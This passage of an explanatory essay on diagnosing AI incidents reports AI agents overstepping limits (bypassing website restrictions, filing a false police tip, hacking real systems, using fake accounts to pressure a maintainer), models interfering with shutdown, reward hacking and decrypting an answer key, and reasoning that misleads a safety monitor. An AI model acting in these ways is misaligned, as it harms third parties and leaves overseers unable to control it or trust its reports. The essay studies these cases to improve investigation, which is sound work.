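An engineer might object that all three incidents are simply bugs, because faulty code produced the wrong objective and correcting the code in time would have prevented the harm. On this view, the root cause is an execution failure, and the specification failure is only a symptom.

The objection is right about prevention. OpenAI and Google both needed better checks on whether their code did what they had already decided. OpenAI didn't need to reconsider whether it wanted cheerful text, and Google didn't need a new policy on reasoning. The difference also matters for blame, since choosing a harmful objective is usually worse than supplying one by accident.

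But another result from Ziegler and colleagues shows that the history of a reward doesn't determine what a model has learned from it. They trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human judgements. The model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers suspected that many labellers were mainly checking for copied text, because that was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

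The summariser learned to copy because labellers rewarded copying, not because of a sign error. Their instructions told them to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the team failed to catch the habit. Yet both the summariser and the model that wrote explicit text had learned successfully from a score that did not measure what the researchers wanted. The second model would have been identical if someone had typed the minus sign on purpose, so examining its weights could not have shown whether the sign was a mistake. That information was in the code's history and the engineers' memories.

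The "root cause" also depends on how far back the investigator looks. The software process failed to catch the sign error, and nobody was watching the training run. Before Grok's update, someone had left retired instructions where live code could load them. An investigator could reasonably call any of these the root cause. A report is more useful if it records both the developer's coding error and the model's wrong objective, because they need separate repairs.

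### What a repair can undo

xAI removed the deprecated code, reorganised the system around it and published the new system prompt on GitHub. Correcting instructions works quickly because the model reads them afresh for each reply and its weights have not changed. The posts themselves were harder to remove. Willison (2025) quotes a later statement from xAI about Grok 4, which had no surname and searched the web when users asked for one. The search turned up the "MechaHitler" meme, with undesirable results. xAI changed the prompts again.

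Correcting the sign in OpenAI's code would not have repaired the GPT-2 model that had already learned to write explicit text. More training with the right reward would have been enough in theory, because the formula for the best possible model depends on the original GPT-2 and not on where training starts. But Ziegler and colleagues found that their models were still well short of that optimum after two million training samples. Reinforcement learning also strengthens good outputs that a model already produces, and this one was producing none. Starting again from the original GPT-2, which the researchers still had because the penalty required it, would have been safer.

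A model that has learned not to mention shortcuts in its reasoning may be harder to correct. Once engineers exclude the reasoning from the penalty, the reward no longer discourages mentions of hacking, but it doesn't encourage them either. In Google's comparison run, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the habit of omitting them would persist. Google could discard the affected model because it was only a small experiment. Anthropic's error affected models that it went on to use, and Redwood points out that if developers use such models' reasoning to start training later ones, the later models could partly inherit the habit. After fixing a fault like this, a developer therefore has to find every model trained while the fault was active and every model that learned from those models' reasoning.

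## AI agents that broke restrictions: bad aim or misreading

Engineers could trace the GPT-2, Grok and Google incidents to mistakes in ordinary software. In 2026 Anthropic had to explain events that were harder to trace. Its Claude models sometimes got around limits on other people's websites while working as *agents*, which browse websites and run programs over many steps without a person approving each one.

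Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts the cases into four groups. Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid a limit in its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and considers the real-world impact minimal.

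Most of the cases came from a review Anthropic began in July of *transcripts*, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. Reviewers started with hacking tests in which internet access should have been off, then moved on to tests in which it was deliberately on, and finally looked for less serious cases. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the behavior is common or rare.

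Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This describes the behaviour more than its cause. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the review, includes two possible causes. If training happens to reward a model for finding loopholes, the model may use them elsewhere, which would be a fault in the training signal. Anthropic also thinks it might have avoided some failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in each test, which would make those failures a fault in the instructions.

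The cases look alike, which suggests that the models were persisting at their tasks. In Park's summary, a model that couldn't open a practice form went to the real one, and a model that ran into a fee looked for a token. Each workaround helped to finish the assigned task, which is decent evidence against a hidden goal. But it doesn't show whether the model had learned to ignore limits or had never been told about them. Anthropic doesn't treat vague instructions as an excuse, because people give agents vague tasks every day.

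### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects tips. Claude filled in the form to say it might have information about an unsolved murder listed there. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam. The site had never forwarded it to them.

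The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after Claude sent it. The department put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable". It said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also stresses that months passed before the police were told. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those months following a false lead.

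"Persistence" doesn't fit this case well, because nothing in the published description suggests that Claude was blocked. It had to invent a task for the page and do it, and the obvious task on a page that collects tips is to leave one. Read literally, the instruction was followed, and the fault lay in its failure to exclude live forms with serious consequences. But most people would expect an assistant not to invent evidence in a murder case even if nobody had forbidden it, and by that standard this was an execution failure. Anthropic seems to take the second view, since it lists the case among forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have".

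### What the rival explanations predict

An investigator can test explanations for an event like this by rerunning the task with different instructions or in a different setting. This is a counterfactual rerun, like those in earlier cases, but it takes much less compute than retraining a model. The rerun is useful only if the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Expected result of a rerun if the explanation is right |
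|---|---|
| The model has an aim the developer did not want | The behaviour continues despite a clear prohibition, and appears in other settings that serve the same aim |
| The model misread an instruction | Clearer wording stops the behaviour |
| The model took the setting for a test | Convincing evidence that real people are affected stops it, with the instructions unchanged |
| The model had conflicting orders | Ranking the orders, or removing one, stops it |
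| The test environment allowed too much | Closing off access prevents the harm, though the model may still attempt it |

A permissive environment can explain why an attempt did damage but not why the model made it, so any of the other explanations could also be true. More than one explanation can also apply to the same incident. For example, a model might put finishing its task above other people's interests and take advantage of a vague instruction to do so.

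The model may also have had no consistent goal. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, asks whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. An investigator can look for the second kind of failure by repeating the task unchanged. If the model does something different and pointless each time, the investigator has little reason to look for an aim.

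For the police tip, engineers could give Haiku 4.5 a harmless copy of the page and repeat the original task. They could then add a sentence either saying that all forms are live or forbidding the model to submit anything. If saying that the forms are live stopped the false tips, the model had probably not recognized that the form was real. If only the prohibition worked, the model apparently needed an explicit order not to mislead the police, which would be more worrying.

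### The shutdown experiments of 2025

The best-known use of this method began with Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI. In 2025 Palisade gave language models simple maths problems and told them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. In one version, the instructions also asked the models to allow the shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could keep working. In 100 runs per model with that request, OpenAI's codex-mini interfered 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once.

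Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested another explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's setup and found that the model treated the maths problems as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle. They then rewrote the instructions to say clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. With the new wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering. When the researchers removed the unfinished task, all the models let themselves be shut down.

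The run without a task is the strongest evidence here against self-preservation. A model with the objective of staying running for its own sake would have had a reason to interfere even with no maths problems left. The result with clearer wording is weaker evidence, because a model could have that objective and still comply with a clear order. Both results are consistent with the model having received two conflicting orders without being told which took priority.

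Palisade then tested more models and wordings. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. In some configurations, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. Clearer and more emphatic instructions changed the rate, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation predicts. But the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. This is hard to explain by ambiguity alone, because a developer's standing instructions normally take precedence over a user's.

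Palisade also found that the rate depended on how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. Some models may have such a tendency, or they may be continuing a familiar kind of story when a prompt resembles one. Anthropic has offered a similar explanation for tests in which Claude used blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, an investigator who found an aim in the model's behaviour would still not know how it got there.

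Rajamanoharan and Nanda's diagnosis seems right for the models and setup they tested, but Palisade's later results count against extending it to every case of interference. The original models still deserve some blame whichever results one relies on, because "Allow yourself to be shut down" is fairly plain English, and a careful assistant that noticed a conflict with its other task could have stopped there.

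Low rates also make reruns hard to interpret. If o4-mini interferes in 1% of runs, another 100 runs with the same wording would show no interference about 37% of the time. An engineer who changed the wording and then saw no interference in 100 runs might credit the change even if it had no effect. With o3's rate of 7%, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is below one in a thousand, so a drop to zero would be much stronger evidence that the change worked.

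### Anthropic withdraws a diagnosis

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic said at the time that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, since Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

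Anthropic withdrew that reading in a much longer assessment on 9 September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said. It also added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The assessment is among the most detailed published investigations of why a model misbehaved, and the three incidents it studied in depth had different explanations.

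Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter the live database of the company that owned the system. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system. It showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation and asked whether the system was real or simulated. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning. Some of it may instead arise because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included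 the false assurance that there was no internet access.

*Resampling* gave more direct evidence. Engineers went back to a chosen point in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen and let it continue. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

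If Mythos 5 had been acting on a mistaken belief, its actions should have changed when its stated belief did. They changed only when the engineers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. In every run, the model then stopped using its original route to publish the package, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model that set out to harm real companies would probably not have stopped, and one that was only mistaken should have become more careful when it wrote that the target might be real. Mythos 5 seems to have treated anything short of certainty as permission to continue, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

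Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise network. When engineers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that it had misread the task's limits, which the instructions had not stated. It was still careless, because it almost never checked its assumption.

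The remaining model, an internal research version, tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When engineers resampled the model, it continued the attack in most runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The original transcript shows only one of many things the model might have done, and on its own it looks like an honest error followed by a proper correction.

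Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Closing the connection was an obvious repair, but the same kind of configuration mistake exposed three models that needed different corrections. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for METR's own investigation.

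### Where changing the instructions can mislead

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows how easily investigators can draw the wrong conclusion from a rerun. Engineers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it came three turns earlier, and in none without it.

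An investigator who tested the changed instruction only in the latest position would probably conclude that the original instructions had been unclear, while one who tested it only in the earlier position might conclude that the model was determined to carry on. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction. Investigators therefore need to vary the position of a changed instruction as well as its wording before using it to infer a model's aims.

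Another weakness of edited transcripts is that the model has often been misbehaving for some time before the edit and may continue the pattern. Rerunning the whole task avoids this, but each run in these incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and a new run may never reach the same situation.

A wording that stops the behaviour may also be unrelated to its cause. A sign forbidding entry to a room will keep out both someone who was lost and someone who meant to steal. Anthropic had the same difficulty in training, where adding exercises designed to improve Claude's conduct made biased reasoning less common, but the company could not identify a root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but its rate did not rise during training, which suggests that this training was not directly rewarding it.

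### Stated reasons

Anthropic interrupted copies of the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. Within the next tenth of the transcript, that share fell to about 15%, even as evidence accumulated that the systems were real.

The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when told the reply was a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some risk and engineers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. The contradictions show that some answers did not accurately report what the model had concluded, but not that it was deliberately lying.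 Anthropic found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading.

The model's reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. No penalty like the one in Google's training run had been applied to the reasoning. A company using such a monitor to sort incidents might have filed this one as a harmless misunderstanding, much as Anthropic did in July.

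Even so, Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Its tools for reading a model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 was less confident than it claimed. Researchers can test such tools on a model in which they have planted a known objective, but after a real incident investigators have no known answer to compare the results with.

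### A second incident and a second investigator

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident of its own in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and its *Incident Report* describes the conditions as permissive. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had disabled some of the developers' safeguards and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

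Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. The model stayed within bounds in the other 34 runs, so open access and missing prohibitions probably don't fully explain the behaviour, though they did make a bad tendency dangerous to real people.

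In August, AISI still didn't know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). AISI researchers then built simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

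This is hard to reconcile with an honest misreading. The best defence of that explanation is that a direct question makes a model consider something it would otherwise have overlooked. Even if that is true, the same thing needs repairing, because a model that considers harm to others only when asked is not safe to leave working alone. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, which suggests that the cause is not specific to Anthropic's training.

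### Models that recognise tests

Any rerun is a test, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip, is an early example. The document Anthropic published with the model, quoted in Willison (2025), omits full results from three scenarios designed to provoke blackmail and other serious misconduct. The model had often written that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation. The same doubt would apply to a rerun of the police tip.

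A model that correctly believes it is being tested may still behave badly. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a model that identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. It would be true to say that the model thought it was only being tested, but that would not make the result an honest attempt at the task.

When models recognize that they are being tested, it is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain some of the improvement. But the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude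 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that the setting is simulated. This recommendation is sensible for deciding whether a model is safe to use, since Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. It is less helpful for diagnosis, because in a simulation, a model that would stop if real people were involved and one that wouldn't can both write that the setting is simulated. Resampling from the transcript of a real incident avoids part of this problem, because most of what the model reads is real. But once the model takes a new action, another model has to generate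 the website's reply, and an unrealistic reply could reveal that the rest is a test.

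## What outsiders can learn from incident databases and reporting rules

Anthropic and AISI could read every step their agents took and rerun the tasks. Most people who study AI failures have only news stories, lawsuits and company statements. Public databases collect these. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative.

Members of the public send reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The editors accept any *alleged* harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry is not a finding that the system was at fault. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents backed by over 3,000 reports (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). It has roughly doubled in size since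 then, with 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares incident databases and notes that causes are optional in their records. The main attempt to add causes is a labelling scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures.

### Inferring a cause from news reports

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a scheme for classifying incidents whose causes outsiders seldom know. An annotator labels the system's goal, meaning the task it performed, then the methods its developers used to build it, and then the technical causes of the failure.

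Their worked example is incident 72. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" on Facebook, because Facebook's software had translated it as "attack them" (AI Incident Database's *Report 1301*). The annotator proceeds as follows:

1. Mark the passages that describe what the system was doing, and record the goal, "Translation". The reports state this directly.
2. Find earlier incidents in the database with the same goal.
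3. Choose likely methods, using those earlier incidents and what experts know about how translation software works.
4. Search again for incidents that share the methods, then choose likely causes from the ones recorded there and from expert knowledge.

The annotator attaches a supporting passage to each label, explains the choice in a comment where necessary, and marks the label "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is probable.

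News reports of the arrest in incident 72 fit several explanations. Facebook's model may have translated badly because it was trained on too little everyday Arabic. Its training may have penalised a dangerous mistranslation no more than a harmless one, which would be a specification failure. Or the model may have had low confidence in the translation, but the software had no rule for withholding it. An investigator would need the training data, the training objective and the model's confidence in that translation to choose between these explanations. Other translation failures can suggest which explanation to check first, but the investigator would still need this evidence to check it.

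### Why goals are easier to label than causes

By late 2022 Pittaras and McGregor had labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes, and marked 51% of all the labels as only "potential". The 51% figure probably understates how uncertain the causes were. If every goal was "known", which is close to the pattern in later data, about 61% of the method and cause labels were "potential".

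By 2024, annotators had labelled 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 2026, none of the labelling schemes the database hosts covers all of it yet. Annotators are still more certain about goals than causes. A July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "Autonomous Driving" as a known goal in 37 incidents and "Face Recognition" in 24, but lists only three potential goals. It lists "Distributional Bias", roughly a skew in the training data, as a known cause in 39 incidents and a potential cause in another 25.

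Goals are easy to label partly because the labels are so broad. "Translation" describes the software's purpose but doesn't show what its training rewarded. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a hospital algorithm that was meant to predict patients' risk but predicted spending instead. An annotator could correctly label its goal as risk prediction and still miss this specification failure.

The most common known cause, "Generalization Failure" (68 incidents), has a similar problem. It could describe a camera that misses cyclists in snow, which is a lapse in competence, or an agent that competently pursues the wrong aim, as the ones in CoinRun did.

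### How a guess can spread

Suppose the database contains ten translation incidents. Poor training data caused five and a badly chosen training objective caused the other five, but the news reports look alike. The first annotator guesses poor data. If later annotators follow the most common earlier label, all ten incidents will be labeled poor data. Anyone who searches the database to classify an eleventh incident will then seem to have a strong reason to choose poor data again, even though it caused only half of the first ten.

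Reasoning from similar cases is sensible when someone has confirmed the earlier causes, as doctors do with common illnesses. It is riskier here because many of the earlier causes are inferences. Pittaras and McGregor's supporting passages and comments are a good safeguard because readers can check whether a label has any basis in the reports, and reviewers can upgrade or downgrade it later, but they don't help someone who only counts labels. A simple improvement would be to leave "potential" causes out of the search for similar incidents.

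The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme asks experts to fill gaps from general knowledge, but *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, does not allow this. Its coders must support every label with an exact quotation from the material or record "unknown". This stricter rule will leave many causes unknown, which seems preferable to guessing in a study of what went wrong. An engineer looking for things to test in a new translation system might reasonably prefer the guesses.

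### Do annotators agree?

Pittaras and McGregor give no figure for how often two people choose the same cause, and neither do Paeth and colleagues, though the latter found with a separate scheme for labelling harms that better definitions reduced disagreement without removing it. Studies of other collections give some idea. Most use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

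where p_o is the share of cases on which annotators agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and measured agreement between labellers with Krippendorff's alpha. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) had language models label incidents involving AI agents. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a language model identified which tasks an AI system was performing, which is close to labelling a goal. Two further studies, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), concern operational failures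 in AI services, where engineers had far better records.

| Study | Material | Label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Quiet Path* | News reports | Task the AI was performing | 0.97 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Public reports | Type of harm | 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Public reports | How the system failed | 0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | Public reports | Root cause | 0.70 |
| *Enhancing reliability* | Production incidents | Root cause | 0.89 |
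| *An Empirical Study* | Internal incident records | Root cause | 0.93 |

The pattern fits the idea that causes are hard to identify from public reports and easier to find in a company's own files, but the studies differ in other ways too. *Enhancing reliability* used only four broad causes and checked 31 incidents. *An Empirical Study* reports the best result after several rounds of labelling. The 0.97 for tasks comes from the same 100 incidents that the researchers used to improve the model's instructions, and the first attempt scored 0.76. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional, because by convention a score below 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions.

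Wang and colleagues' figures show why the correction for chance matters. The model GPT-5.6-luna relabelled 72 incidents without seeing the existing labels. In 66 cases it matched them on whether there was an attacker, and in 55 it matched them on the root cause, but the kappas were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70. Most of the incidents had no attacker, so two labellers would often agree on that by chance. The test was not fully independent, because the same model had settled disagreements between the two original labellers.

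Thin reports remain a problem even when several models label them. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used votes from three language models to label 6,639 incidents, but it treats its counts for harms described in news-style summaries as less reliable than those for security flaws.

Even careful annotators can agree on a wrong answer if they rely on the same inaccurate report. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available, 76 needed correcting, usually in a number, a date or a model's name, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline attributed the deletion of a Swedish television show's finished season to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation found that human error was to blame.

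### Rules that choose the verdict in advance

Many incidents have several causes, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. Wang and colleagues take the cause closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database, they label the incident "wrong target" even if the agent's task was unclear. Jiao and colleagues likewise record the most immediate failure. In one of their cases, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police then handcuffed a student. They label this a reliability failure, although they observe that the model's error was ordinary and that the harm was so serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded.

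Rules like these make labelling more consistent, but they favour execution failures. The wrong deletion and the false alarm were the last things to go wrong, after the unclear task and the missing confirmation step. A reader who counts the labels could conclude that AI systems mostly fail to carry out good instructions, even though the rule accounts for part of that result.

The choice of incidents matters just as much. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 76 of 89 attacks demonstrated by researchers worked by planting instructions in material the agent read, compared with only two of 72 incidents that harmed people or organisations outside a demonstration. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes together how often people report a problem, how widely they use the system, and how often it does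 harm per use. The database's 68 generalisation failures therefore can't show that such failures are more common than wrong objectives.

### Testing a reported cause without the company's logs

Outsiders can do more than label. Wang and colleagues treat a news report as a claim about cause and effect, and test it with a counterfactual rerun. They build an offline copy of the situation that includes the blamed hazard, *H*, and another copy that lacks only that hazard. For a given model they then estimate

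τ = Pr(harm | H present) − Pr(harm | H removed).

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it many times to change nothing without permission. The report attributed the deletion to development work and the live site sharing a database. In a copy of this setup with a shared database, current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs, but the records survived all 15 runs in a copy where tests used a temporary database.

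Across 108 such reconstructions, agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the reconstructions, but that figure includes 39 in which they succeeded only after trying older or weaker models or revising the setup.

Such a reconstruction is much better evidence than a label. It shows that the blamed hazard can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the actual incident, because the outsiders had to guess at details such as the system prompt and often used a different model. It also doesn't settle which standard to judge the system by. For example, the Replit agent broke an explicit order, which looks like faulty execution, but whoever connected its tests to live data had also specified the working environment badly.

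### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information someone would need to find the causes of an agent's behaviour instead of guessing. The first is *activity logs* of everything that went into and came out of the agent, including its instructions, written reasoning and actions. The second is *system documentation and access*, meaning records of how the developer trained the model and what changed in each version, and a way to run the same version again. The third is *information about tools*, such as what a browser or database allowed the agent to do and what errors it returned.

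The instructions in the log show what people asked the system to do. Training records show what the developer rewarded, and a change log shows which rewards were new. With access to the same version of the system, investigators can do reruns.

Current incident databases hold almost none of the information needed to tell a wrong objective from faulty execution. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a South Korean chatbot that insulted minority groups, for which the AI Incident Database lists the cause as distributional bias. Better records might show whether the instructions given to human raters had biased their feedback. If so, the fault would lie in the instructions, which could be rewritten.

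Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. If a customer's agent had sent the false murder tip to Philadelphia's police, a 30-day log might well have been deleted before anyone noticed.

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups: *system factors*, such as training and the system prompt; *contextual factors*, such as the task and the tools; and *cognitive errors*, such as overlooking a warning. They concede that a reward function fits the first two, because it is part of the system but also expresses a goal that comes from the task. They recommend choosing whichever category points to a useful repair, since a developer could either redesign the reward or state the task more clearly. That advice is reasonable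 for an engineer but less useful to a court, because the developer writes the reward while a customer may have set the task.

Their category of cognitive errors also includes both doing the intended task badly and doing an unintended task, so an investigator who only assigns an incident to that category has not yet separated a mistake from a bad aim. Even a developer with full records may find that hard. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that Anthropic's account of who acted in its hacking incidents stayed the same between July and September, but its account of why they acted changed.

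Sidhu and colleagues found gaps at every stage before an investigation starts. Unlike other high-risk industries, AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Only about half of the 11 developers whose public policies they reviewed described a dedicated process for investigating incidents. Official forms also handle causes differently. On the European Commission's draft form, people report what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave firm answers to a later report. Under the OECD's framework, they state from the start whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Sidhu and colleagues propose that people filing a first report mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. This seems their most useful proposal, because it would stop an early guess from being recorded as an established cause.

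### What the law makes developers report

A few laws now require developers to tell governments about serious incidents.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Originally due in August 2026; the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025 |
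| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, as above | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | From 2027 |

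Article 73 gives providers 15 days to report in most cases, 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of infrastructure. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with an AI-specific reporting duty as of May 2026. They also note that none of these laws requires anyone to publish the individual reports, so databases built from public sources may gain little from them.

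The AI Act goes further than SB 53 in preserving evidence of causes. It requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The required technical documentation must also state what the system is designed to optimise. A regulator who read this documentation for the hospital algorithm would have seen that the target was cost. For a model like GPT-4o, whose reward combined many signals, a general description would reveal much less.

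A report under SB 53 needs only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It need not give a cause. Many of the failures in earlier sections would probably not qualify, since neither GPT-4o's flattery nor the false murder tip clearly meets the law's definition.

One of California's reporting triggers also depends on the diagnosis. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic spent weeks on experiments to decide whether Mythos 5 had been deceptive or merely mistaken, and the answer was still uncertain. A developer that settles quickly on "mistaken" may conclude that it has nothing to report.

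### When a court can presume the defect

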